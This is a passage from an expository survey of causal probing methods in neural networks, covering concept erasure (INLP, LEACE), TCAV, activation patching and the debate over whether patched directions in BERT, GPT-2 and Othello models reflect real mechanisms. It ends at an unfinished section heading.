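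In these experiments BERT could see the word it had to predict. Because BERT learned mainly by filling in hidden words, Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the word hidden, which lowered the starting accuracy to about 57 per cent. Removing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy to 33.3 per cent, while removing random directions reduced it only to 54.6 per cent. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 4.7 per cent whether they removed the concept or random directions, so this version of the test gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

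Removing coarse part of speech mostly harmed BERT's predictions of grammatical words. Its accuracy at predicting hidden conjunctions dropped from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent, and for determiners such as "the" it dropped from 82.3 to 16.6, but for nouns it dropped only from 42.9 to 34.3. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Elazar and colleagues concluded that part of speech matters most for classes with few members. Knowing that a word belongs to such a class also greatly narrows down which word it is, so removing part of speech may remove much of the word's identity too.

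### When removal takes the wrong feature

Toy case B shows how that kind of damage can mislead. The activation is h = t, the review's sentiment, and the probe for tense works only because tense and sentiment agree in 90 per cent of reviews. Projecting out the probe direction sets every activation to 0, so the network classifies every review as negative and its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. From amnesic probing, we would conclude that the network uses tense, although the activation never contained tense.

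The two controls may not catch the mistake. If sentiment occupied one coordinate out of a hundred, removing a random direction would hardly affect it, so removing "tense" would look far more harmful than removing a random direction. And if we attached the correct tense to each activation after the removal and retrained the output layer, the new layer could guess sentiment from tense and be right 90 per cent of the time. Most of the lost accuracy would come back, which would seem to confirm that losing tense had caused the drop.

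Damage can also occur when the activation does contain the concept. Take a network that reads only t from the activation (t, c), together with the mixed probe from the previous section, which gives t and c equal weight. Projecting out its direction, (1, 1), replaces t with

t' = t − (t + c)/2 = (t − c)/2.

The network's answer flips for the activation (1, 3), where t' is −1, but not for (1, −3), where t' is 2. The answer now depends on c, which had no effect before the projection mixed it into the coordinate the network uses. A second round would remove the only remaining direction.

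Kumar and colleagues prove that INLP does this kind of damage under the same conditions that make a probe use correlated features, and that later rounds cannot undo damage from the first. They then tested INLP on trained networks that did not use the concept, because it had never varied in their training data. A sound test should leave such networks unharmed. On the artificial sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, at every strength of correlation between concept and task, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, accuracy fell to the level of guessing at every correlation above zero. In two networks that classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60 per cent. Under amnesic probing, all these results would have been taken as evidence that the network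 used the concept.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. When the concept and task labels in the artificial sentences agreed 80 per cent of the time, accuracy first dropped after about seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length altered the network's predicted probability by about 25 per cent, more than before the removal began. Kumar and colleagues recommend first trying any removal method on a network known not to use the concept, and distrusting the method if that network uses the concept afterwards.

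### Measuring completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring the quality of an intervention before interpreting its effect. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the target concept and selective if it leaves other concepts alone. To check both, they trained separate validation probes on data that was not used to train the intervention's own probes and in which the target and non-target concepts are uncorrelated.

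Suppose a concept has k possible values. After a perfect removal, the validation probe should give each value the same probability, 1/k. Completeness measures how close it comes:

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · d(P, uniform),

where P is the validation probe's output after removal and d is the total variation distance, which for two values is simply the difference in the probability of either one. If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, d is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Selectivity is calculated from the validation probe for another concept:

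selectivity = 1 − d(Q after, Q before) / m,

where Q is that probe's output and m is the largest change possible from its starting value. If the probability of the other concept moves from 0.9 to 0.7, d is 0.2, m is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.78. This differs from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. Canby and colleagues combine their two scores into a third, reliability, which is their harmonic mean. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of zero if it leaves the concept fully intact.

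They tested interventions on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", in which BERT has to fill in the verb. The target concept was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the other concept was whether the noun just before the verb, "keys", is singular or plural. At the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, for a reliability of 0.46. RLACE, another removal method, did slightly worse. AlterRep, which uses the same probes as INLP but pushes each activation to the opposite side of the probes' boundaries, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, for a reliability of 0.83. Making any of the interventions stronger eventually lowered its selectivity, and no method was reliable at every layer.

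Canby and colleagues suggest that the low scores for removal come from the idea of removal itself. "Boy" has a plural counterpart, but no English noun lacks number, so an activation without number corresponds to no possible sentence. The validation probe was not trained on such activations, so its output may be a poor guide to what remains. The model's later layers were not trained on them either, so some of the harm from removal may come from the unfamiliar input, whether or not those layers use the concept.

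The scores depend on which other concepts the researcher checks. Only one was checked in this experiment, so damage to anything else, such as the word's identity, would not have lowered selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to newer models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and reports an intervention with perfect completeness there. Like AlterRep, the methods it compares change a concept's value instead of deleting it, which avoids the problem of inputs that cannot exist.

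### Removing a concept in one step

INLP takes many rounds because each round removes only the direction a probe uses to predict the concept, and other directions may also carry information about it. Suppose two coordinates, a and b, both average 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but b is much noisier. A probe may then rely almost entirely on a, with weights w close to (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves b, which the next probe can still use to predict the concept. If we instead remove the direction between the two class averages, (1, 1), both classes have the same average after one step.

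Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that making the averages coincide is exactly what is needed. When every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, a family that includes the usual ones for training probes. When the averages differ, some linear probe can. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes them equal while changing the activations as little as possible, in terms of average squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept it amounts to

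h' = h − [δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ.

Here μ is the average of all activations, δ is the difference between the two class averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The fraction measures how strongly h shows the concept, giving less weight to noisy directions. LEACE multiplies δ by this fraction and subtracts the result from h. INLP instead uses one direction, w, for both measuring and subtracting. Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE removes part-of-speech information more effectively than INLP and distorts the activations less.

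*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original six tests with both methods and with mean projection, a simpler method that removes the differences between class averages without adjusting for noise. The table gives word accuracy with the word visible. Before removal, this accuracy was 94.1 per cent.

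| Word accuracy after removal, % (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

The INLP result for fine part of speech did not replicate. Elazar and colleagues found that removing random directions left 56.5 per cent accuracy, but in the new run it left 4.9 per cent, less than INLP did. INLP needed 765 directions this time, up from 585, and the number varies with the random start of training. The random control may also be unfair. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues hid the word, INLP's 738 directions for grammatical relations overlapped so much that removing them eliminated only 425 independent dimensions. Random directions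 hardly overlap, so the control probably removed far more than INLP did.

LEACE removed at most 45 directions for any property, and removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point. All three properties now passed the control, including grammatical relations, for which INLP had given no usable result. But the effects were much smaller than in the first study. Removing fine part of speech lowered accuracy by 23 points instead of 82, and removing coarse part of speech lowered it by 4 instead of 32. Most of the damage in the first study therefore came from the method of removal. Giving the labels back after LEACE restored accuracy to between 96.6 and 96.8 per cent for all three properties. These figures come from a single run, and the tests on named entities and phrase boundaries could not be repeated because the data were not available.

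The table also shows that the size of a drop is a poor measure of how much a model relies on a concept, because the drop depends on the method used to remove it. A probe for grammatical relations scored 14.3 per cent after both mean projection and LEACE, a little above the majority baseline. Yet mean projection reduced the model's word accuracy by 14.6 points, twice the 7.3-point drop after LEACE.

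### When concept and answer go together

LEACE avoids needless damage, but it does not solve the problem in case B. There the averages for past and present tense differ because most past-tense reviews are positive, and the only way to make the averages equal is to remove sentiment. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Whenever a yes-or-no concept is correlated with the task's answer, erasing it from the data as a whole must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept linearly readable among inputs that share an answer.

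To see why, suppose a richer network gives each review a score, with positive reviews averaging d points more than negative ones, regardless of tense. As in case B, 90 per cent of past-tense reviews are positive and 10 per cent of present-tense ones are, so past-tense reviews score 0.8d more on average. Erasure has to remove this difference, and can do so by lowering the score of every past-tense review by 0.8d relative to the present-tense ones. Positive past-tense reviews then average only 0.2d more than negative present-tense ones, down from d. These are the most common kinds of positive and negative review, so the network will confuse many of them even though it never used tense. Among positive reviews, the score also now differs by tense.

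He and colleagues study this as a privacy problem, in which a hospital shares a network's activations instead of the X-rays. In a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays, 88 per cent of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without a tube. After LEACE erased the tube from activations meant for diagnosing collapsed lungs, an attacker could still detect it among images with the same diagnosis, and a linear classifier diagnosed collapsed lungs less accurately. Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the average activations of images with and without a tube only within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the lost accuracy without leaking appreciably more about the tube within each diagnosis.

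The same change would give amnesic probing the right answer in both toy cases. In case B, all positive reviews have the same activation, so there is nothing to equalise and the predictions stay the same. In case A, the method would remove c, which the network ignores. But the change would not help with the BERT experiments, because it needs inputs with the same answer but different values of the concept. BERT's answer is a word, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech. So even the careful LEACE results cannot fully separate BERT's use of part of speech from damage to information about the word's identity.

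### Where a used concept can survive removal

The errors described so far make a model appear to use a concept that it does not use. The opposite error occurs when the model uses the concept from a direction other than the probe's. In the example with a clean coordinate a and a noisy coordinate b, suppose the model uses b. The probe direction lies along a, so removing it leaves the model's predictions intact, and one might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept.

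In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) found this kind of redundancy in BERT. They evaluate a concept subspace, the set of directions a method assigns to a concept, by its containment and disentanglement. Containment is high if a probe can read the concept inside the subspace (high retention) but not outside it (low leakage). Disentanglement is high if a probe cannot read another concept inside the subspace (high purity) and removing the subspace does not make that other concept harder to read (low interference).

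One study used short biographies labelled with gender and profession to compare two subspaces of BERT's activations, one found by logistic regression, the standard linear probe, and the other by LEACE. Probes could read gender equally well from either subspace and from the whole activation. Almost no gender information remained outside the LEACE subspace, but a substantial amount remained outside the logistic regression subspace. BERT therefore encodes gender in more than one place, and a good probe direction is only one of several from which gender could be read. A study that removed only that direction could miss the model's use of gender.

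The choice of method also affected which concepts appeared to be separate. Removing LEACE's subspace for profession made gender harder to read, but removing the subspace found by logistic regression did not. Removing gender hardly affected profession. Gender has two values and occupies a single direction, while the 28 professions take up many more directions, so they have more chance of overlapping with another concept.

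LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it. Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE and other removal methods to HuBERT, a speech model, using recordings of 40 speakers, and tested them on 40 others. LEACE did best overall, but considerable information about who was speaking remained. Fitting it on 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Enlarging the speaker subspace removed more speaker information, but the subspace then also contained more information about speech sounds. A researcher therefore needs to check a removal with a new probe on new data before interpreting the model's behaviour.

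Such a check can still miss non-linear traces. Suppose one coordinate is 3 or −3 when the concept is present and 1 or −1 when it is absent. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer can read the concept from the coordinate's absolute value. EleutherAI, a research group that develops LEACE, warns that a version that uses each input's correct label can increase non-linearly readable information even as it removes the linear kind.

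The model may also keep a copy of the concept at another word. In "The keys to the cabinet", it might store the subject's number at "keys" and copy it to "cabinet", where it predicts the verb. If we erase number only at "cabinet" in a middle layer, the next layer can copy it again from "keys". The model then still predicts the correct verb, even though it needs number to do so. Erasing number at every word would reveal that need, provided no copy survives elsewhere.

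Elazar and colleagues found that later layers can recover information removed from an earlier one. With the input words visible, they removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, then trained new probes on the layers above. These probes scored only 5.7 to 12.7 points below normal, compared with 16.6 to 46.4 points below when the information was removed from a later layer. The experiment does not show how the information came back. It may have survived in non-linear form or passed through the special markers that BERT adds to each text, which the researchers did not edit. Belrose and colleagues devised concept scrubbing, which makes recovery harder by applying LEACE at every layer in turn.

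### What a drop, or no drop, permits one to conclude

A drop in accuracy shows that the prediction depends on something in the removed directions. If removing the same number of independent random directions lowers accuracy much less, we can rule out the amount removed as the cause. To attribute the drop to the concept, we also need evidence that the directions don't carry some other feature the model uses. The best evidence comes from fitting the eraser on data where the concept and the answer are uncorrelated, or separately within each answer, and from showing that the same procedure doesn't lower the accuracy of a network that ignores the concept. Nobody has removed the correlation between part of speech and the predicted word for BERT, so the drop there is evidence that BERT uses part of speech, but not proof.

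If accuracy doesn't drop, the model can make these predictions without the information removed at that layer. This is evidence that the model doesn't use the concept only if the removal was thorough, meaning that new probes, including non-linear ones, fail on the edited activations and on those of later layers. Average accuracy can also hide an effect on a few inputs, so it is better to compare individual predictions too.

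The negative result for BERT's phrase boundaries is fairly convincing because they were removed at the last layer. The output step after that layer is linear and uses only the activation of the word being predicted, so it could not have used a copy of the boundary information stored at another word, and it had little chance of using a non-linear trace. But the result applies only to that step. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, removing phrase starts hurt word prediction most at layers 5 and 7, though only slightly, and removing phrase ends hurt it most at layer 6. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but not at the end, where a probe can still find them.

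## Testing use by changing the concept

Removing a concept can harm a model simply by leaving it with activations that no input would produce. A researcher can instead change the concept's value, for example from singular to plural, in either the model's input or its activations. This is a more demanding test because the researcher can predict which way the output should move, and general damage is unlikely to move it in that direction.

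### Inputs that reveal a concept

In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Two pieces form a "bridge" if either of two empty cells would connect them, so if the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an AlphaZero agent uses bridges and eight other such patterns. AlphaZero combines a neural network that suggests moves with a search that plays out their consequences. For the bridge, the researchers built boards on which the agent's chain was complete except for one bridge. The opponent then took one of the two cells, and the agent could win only by taking the other.

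By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that indicate where to move, but it did worse with patterns that indicate where not to move. For example, "dead" cells cannot affect the outcome whoever fills them, yet the agent made pointless moves in 25 per cent of the dead-cell tests.

Linear probes could also read the patterns from the network, but Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the agent's moves depended on what the probes read. The agent might have passed the tests in other ways. A general rule for blocking might have been enough for the first group of patterns, because all the boards for that group required the agent to stop an opponent who was about to win. The search could also find the right move by looking ahead. It began to pass the tests earlier in training than the network's own suggestions did, and performance on the tests began to improve before the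 probes' accuracy did. The researchers therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for having a concept.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, combined input changes with tests on the activations. They used five image networks and 18 invented classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for instance, consists of ovals in a horizontal layout with clean edges. The networks met three of the four criteria:

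| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Change one property of an image and leave the rest the same | About 98 per cent of images classified correctly |
| Reusable | Train a probe for a property on some classes and test it on others | About 75 per cent accuracy in the harder setting, well above chance |
| Modular | Remove one property from the activations and probe for the others | Other properties mostly still readable |
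| Causal | Remove one property from the activations and classify the image | Accuracy on that property still far above chance |

The first result shows that the networks' answers depend on shape, so the failure on the last test must have another explanation. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "horizontal ovals" as a unit, separately from "horizontal" and "oval", and use only the unit to name the class. They also acknowledge that the removal method may be at fault. They removed only the first direction that INLP found, and a model can still use a concept through other directions. Further rounds of INLP harmed the classification of every property, including those they were trying to preserve.

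Changing the input changes the concept everywhere in the network. This can show that a model's behaviour depends on the concept, but not that the model uses the encoding a probe has found. To test whether the model uses that encoding, a researcher has to change the activation itself.

### Sensitivity along the probe direction

The smallest possible change is an infinitesimal step along the probe direction. Kim and colleagues built a test on this idea called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Let F(h) be the score that the rest of the network gives to a class, such as "zebra", when the activation is h. Let v be the concept vector for "striped", scaled to length 1. The network's sensitivity to stripes for a photograph x is the derivative of F along v:

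S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [F(h(x) + εv) − F(h(x))] / ε = ∇F(h(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇F lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If S(x) is positive, a tiny step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's examples for which this holds:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues refit the vector against different random images and calculate the score each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the concept had no consistent influence. The test ruled out "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras at one layer. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a study of attacks on such tools, describes a variant that averages the derivatives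 themselves and compares the result with that for random images. This variant accounts for the size of the effect, which the original score ignores because it uses only the sign.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption written across the bottom. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. Testing each network on photographs without captions showed how much it had relied on them. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores reflected this. For cucumbers, the balance varied between networks, and the scores closely matched it. Fifty people tried to answer the same question using saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. They identified the more important concept only 52 per cent of the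 time, about as often as by guessing.

TCAV still depends on the probe having found the right direction. In toy case A, the activation is (t, c), the score for "positive" is t, and the network ignores the tense, c. The correct probe direction, (0, 1), gives a derivative of zero. But a probe trained on data in which t and c are correlated may have the direction (1, 1)/√2, which gives a derivative of about 0.71 for every review. The TCAV score is 1, although tense has no influence. Even a slight but consistent tilt towards t would give a score of 1, because the score depends only on the derivative's sign. Refitting the probe wouldn't reveal the problem if every refit used data with the same correlation.

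A derivative also describes only what happens close to the current activation. Suppose a class score depends on a concept coordinate c as F(c) = c³ − 2c, with c = −1 when the concept is absent and c = 1 when it is present. The derivative, 3c² − 2, equals 1 at both points, so by TCAV's measure the concept always raises the score. But adding the concept lowers the score from F(−1) = 1 to F(1) = −1. The derivative reliably predicts the effect of adding a concept only where the rest of the computation is close to linear. Elsewhere, one has to make the full change and observe the output.

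### Replacing the concept's value

Activation patching makes that full change by copying a value from another input. Let h_A be the activation for an input with the concept, h_B the activation for an input without it, and v the probe direction, scaled to length 1. Patching from A into B along v gives

h_B' = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v.

The new activation matches A's along v and B's in every direction perpendicular to v. If the probe uses several mutually perpendicular directions, the researcher replaces the value along each of them. The rest of the model then runs on the new activation. In toy case A, patching along (0, 1) changes only the tense, so the answer stays the same, as it should.

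*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) used a related method to study how BERT chooses between "is" and "are". In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb has to agree with "skater". A model that wrongly placed the verb inside the clause "the officers love" would make it agree with "officers". The researchers hid the verb and changed whether its activation encoded a position inside or outside the clause. They expected "inside" to make errors more likely and "outside" to make them less likely. They expected no effect if both nouns had the same number or if there was no relative clause, because the clause boundary doesn't affect the verb in those sentences.

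They used AlterRep, which Canby and colleagues later found to be more reliable than removal. It starts from the probe directions that INLP finds, eight in this case. To encode "inside", it flips the sign of the activation's component along each direction where the probe classifies the word as outside, then multiplies all eight components by four. Other multipliers gave similar trends. Unlike patching, AlterRep does not copy values from a real sentence. The probes' training sentences had only past-tense verbs, such as "liked", which have the same form in the singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to carry the verb's number directly.

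The results partly matched the predictions. BERT originally gave the wrong verb about 8 per cent of the probability it assigned to "is" and "are" together. Encoding "inside" raised this by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7 of 12. Encoding "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but the probability was already low and had little room to fall. In sentences where BERT had originally favoured the wrong verb, encoding "outside" lowered it by up to 16 points. Sentences in which the boundary should not matter showed no significant change. Changing ten random subspaces of the same size had small effects that did not follow the predicted pattern.

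Only changes to the middle layers had the expected effects, although probes could detect clause boundaries accurately at every layer. This fits the amnesic probing results, in which removing information about phrase boundaries was slightly harmful in BERT's middle layers and harmless at the last. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly, so the probes must have found something more general than the wording of one construction.

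Li and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a small language model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes with a hidden layer could read the contents of each square from the model's activations. When they edited the activations so that the probe read a different board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so the model could not have been recalling a similar game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that linear probes work well if they label discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Moving the activations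 along these probes' directions also changed the predicted moves.

### How a patch can open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a patch can have exactly the predicted effect even if the model never uses the patched direction. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

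h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. If we patch the third unit's value from the input 5 into the input 1, the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected.

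Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units. The activation (1, 0, 1) has a value of 1/√2 along v, and (5, 0, 5) has a value of 5/√2. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times v, and gives

h' = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), y = 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The output is again 5, although neither patched unit carries any signal in normal operation. The first unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch transfers it to the second unit, which can affect the output. No input to this network could produce (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is always 0.

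An ordinary probe wouldn't choose this direction. If its weights start at zero, training gives equal weight to the first and third units and none to the second, because the second never varies. Patching along the resulting direction, (1, 0, 1)/√2, produces (5, 0, 5), the network's real activation for the input 5. The danger is greater when someone searches for a direction by its effect on the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by adjusting a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended.

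Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete a sentence that names two people, such as Mary and John, and then has John give something to someone. The correct completion is "Mary", the name that is not repeated. Earlier work had found that some components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later components use this signal to choose the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a list of 768 numbers to which each component adds its output. The earlier work had also found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little to the task. This block computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into the 768 that it adds to the stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions cannot affect anything later.

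The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP block and one in the residual stream, both meant to carry the order of the names. They patched between sentences in which the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it. For the "connected part" of the MLP direction, they excluded components that could not affect the output. For the "connected part" of the residual-stream direction, they excluded the three main components that read the signal.

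| What was patched in GPT-2 | Preference reduced by, % | Predictions changed to the wrong name, % |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP: connected part of that direction | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: connected part of that direction | 127.5 | 63.1 |

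In the MLP block, patching one direction nearly halved the preference, while patching the entire activation slightly strengthened it. Most of the single direction's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues excluded the disconnected part. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, the researchers could still find a direction with a stronger effect than the original MLP direction. Because such a direction exists regardless of what the block has learned, finding one is poor evidence that the block represents the order of the names.

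They expect the problem to be common. If one component writes a signal to the residual stream and another reads it several layers later, any MLP block in between also receives the signal. Its activations will probably include a disconnected direction that varies with the signal and a dormant one that can influence the later component. The researchers also found such directions for factual recall. Patching one direction in GPT-2 XL could make the model complete a sentence about one landmark with the location of another, but patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

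### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. Excluding that part may therefore weaken the effect of a good patch.

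Their example is the third unit of the toy network, which both groups regard as faithful. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 with only the connected part raises the output to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the check. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, which makes it look more faithful than the third unit.

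Makelov and colleagues rescale the connected part to length 1 before patching, which changes the result. Both connected parts become the same direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The third unit then passes the check, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make it look even worse. The illusory direction also passes. With or without rescaling, the check cannot separate the good direction from the bad one in this network.

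Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Their own DAS directions changed the model's prediction in 70 per cent of cases in the residual stream but only 4 per cent in the MLP block. They take the second figure to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP block, so there is no successful patch there to explain. The reduction in the model's preference for the right name can also be large when its behaviour hardly changes. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model has lost about half its preference but still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so one that consistently shifts the log-odds halfway is important even if it can't change the answer alone. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on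 the same pair.

A deeper disagreement is about what counts as the true explanation. The MLP block might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, and a patch that changed only one of them would reveal real structure. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also show that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the illusory direction take the place of the faithful one. But they think it unlikely that so many MLP blocks contain signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since they could find such a direction in a block with random weights.

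The reply weakens the check based on disconnected parts, but not the comparison with the whole activation. If replacing everything an MLP block computes doesn't move the answer towards the wrong name, then the model doesn't rely on the block's normal output to determine which name came first. Wu and colleagues' own figures also support the residual stream over the MLP block as the source of this information. Both groups therefore agree that DAS found a useful direction in GPT-2's residual stream, but they disagree about what the MLP direction means.

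### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

A more general problem arises if researchers allow non-linear methods for finding concepts. DAS usually looks for linear directions, but one could first transform the activations with a flexible, reversible function, patch some of the transformed coordinates, and convert the result back. Researchers evaluate such a mapping by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the patched network gives the answer that a proposed algorithm would give after the same change to one of its variables. A high score is supposed to show that the network implements the algorithm.

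*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task if there is no limit on the mapping between them. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible answer can be produced by some activation. Roughly speaking, the first lets a sufficiently complicated mapping identify the input and compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. The second ensures that, after the variable is changed, the mapping can select an activation that produces the required answer. The mapping can therefore carry out the algorithm itself. The other assumptions concern the set of possible inputs and whether the network has enough suitably ordered parts for the algorithm's steps.

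One task in their experiments was to decide whether two comparisons, x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, have the same result. The proposed algorithm makes each comparison separately and then compares the results. In a small trained network, linear mappings fitted this algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With non-linear mappings, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex mapping also exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights, which could not do the task.

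Sutter and colleagues then matched Pythia models to an algorithm for choosing between two names, as in the GPT-2 task. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear and reappear. Non-linear mappings reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

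The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In practice, none of the mappings exceeded about 50 per cent accuracy when the proposed algorithm had to copy x₁ and use it later, which the researchers attribute to a mapping that was too small. But the accuracies above were measured on examples not used in training, so the mappings' success was not limited to memorised examples.

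This brings back the dispute about how powerful a probe should be. An unlimited probe can find any concept in any layer that preserves the input, and an unlimited mapping can also make the network behave as if it used the concept, so intervening on the activations does not by itself solve the problem. Restricting the mapping to linear directions prevents this result, but it assumes that the network encodes its concepts linearly. The restriction also does not protect completely, since the MLP block with random weights still yielded an effective linear direction.

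### Which results withstand the objections

Both objections are strongest when researchers have searched for an intervention that produces the desired output. A flexible enough search may find one regardless of how the model normally produces that output. Results are more convincing when researchers find the direction using only concept labels, then test its effect on the output.

Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on BERT meets this condition. They fitted the directions to labels for words inside and outside relative clauses, not to BERT's choice between "is" and "are". A general disturbance would not explain why errors rose when the nouns differed in number but not when they matched, or why random subspaces didn't reproduce the pattern. They also changed the full output of a layer instead of the inside of an MLP block, which makes it less likely that the change activated a dormant pathway.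 The experiment still can't show that the eight directions carried only information about clause boundaries, and Canby and colleagues' measurements suggest that AlterRep somewhat disturbs other properties.

The Othello results have similar strengths. The researchers fitted the probes to the contents of the board, and the edited board determined in advance which moves should become legal. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe might have been flexible enough to compute the board state itself instead of reading it from the model, but the later success of linear probes makes this less likely.

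The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 came from a search for an effect, so it needs more support. Makelov and colleagues tested it on sentences with new names, objects and wording, where patching it had a similar effect to patching the whole activation. They also calculated, without using DAS, the direction to which the later name-choosing components are most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also showed that the components already known to signal the order of the names write to the DAS direction. Unlike a change in the output alone, this evidence connects the direction to the parts of the model that produce the signal and the parts that use it.

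Sutter and colleagues' results also mean that any method that searches for an effect needs an untrained network as a comparison. If the same search succeeds there, its success on the trained model shows only that someone can control the output from the layer tested. It is not evidence that training taught the model to use the concept.

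## Why the direction that reads a concept may not drive the prediction

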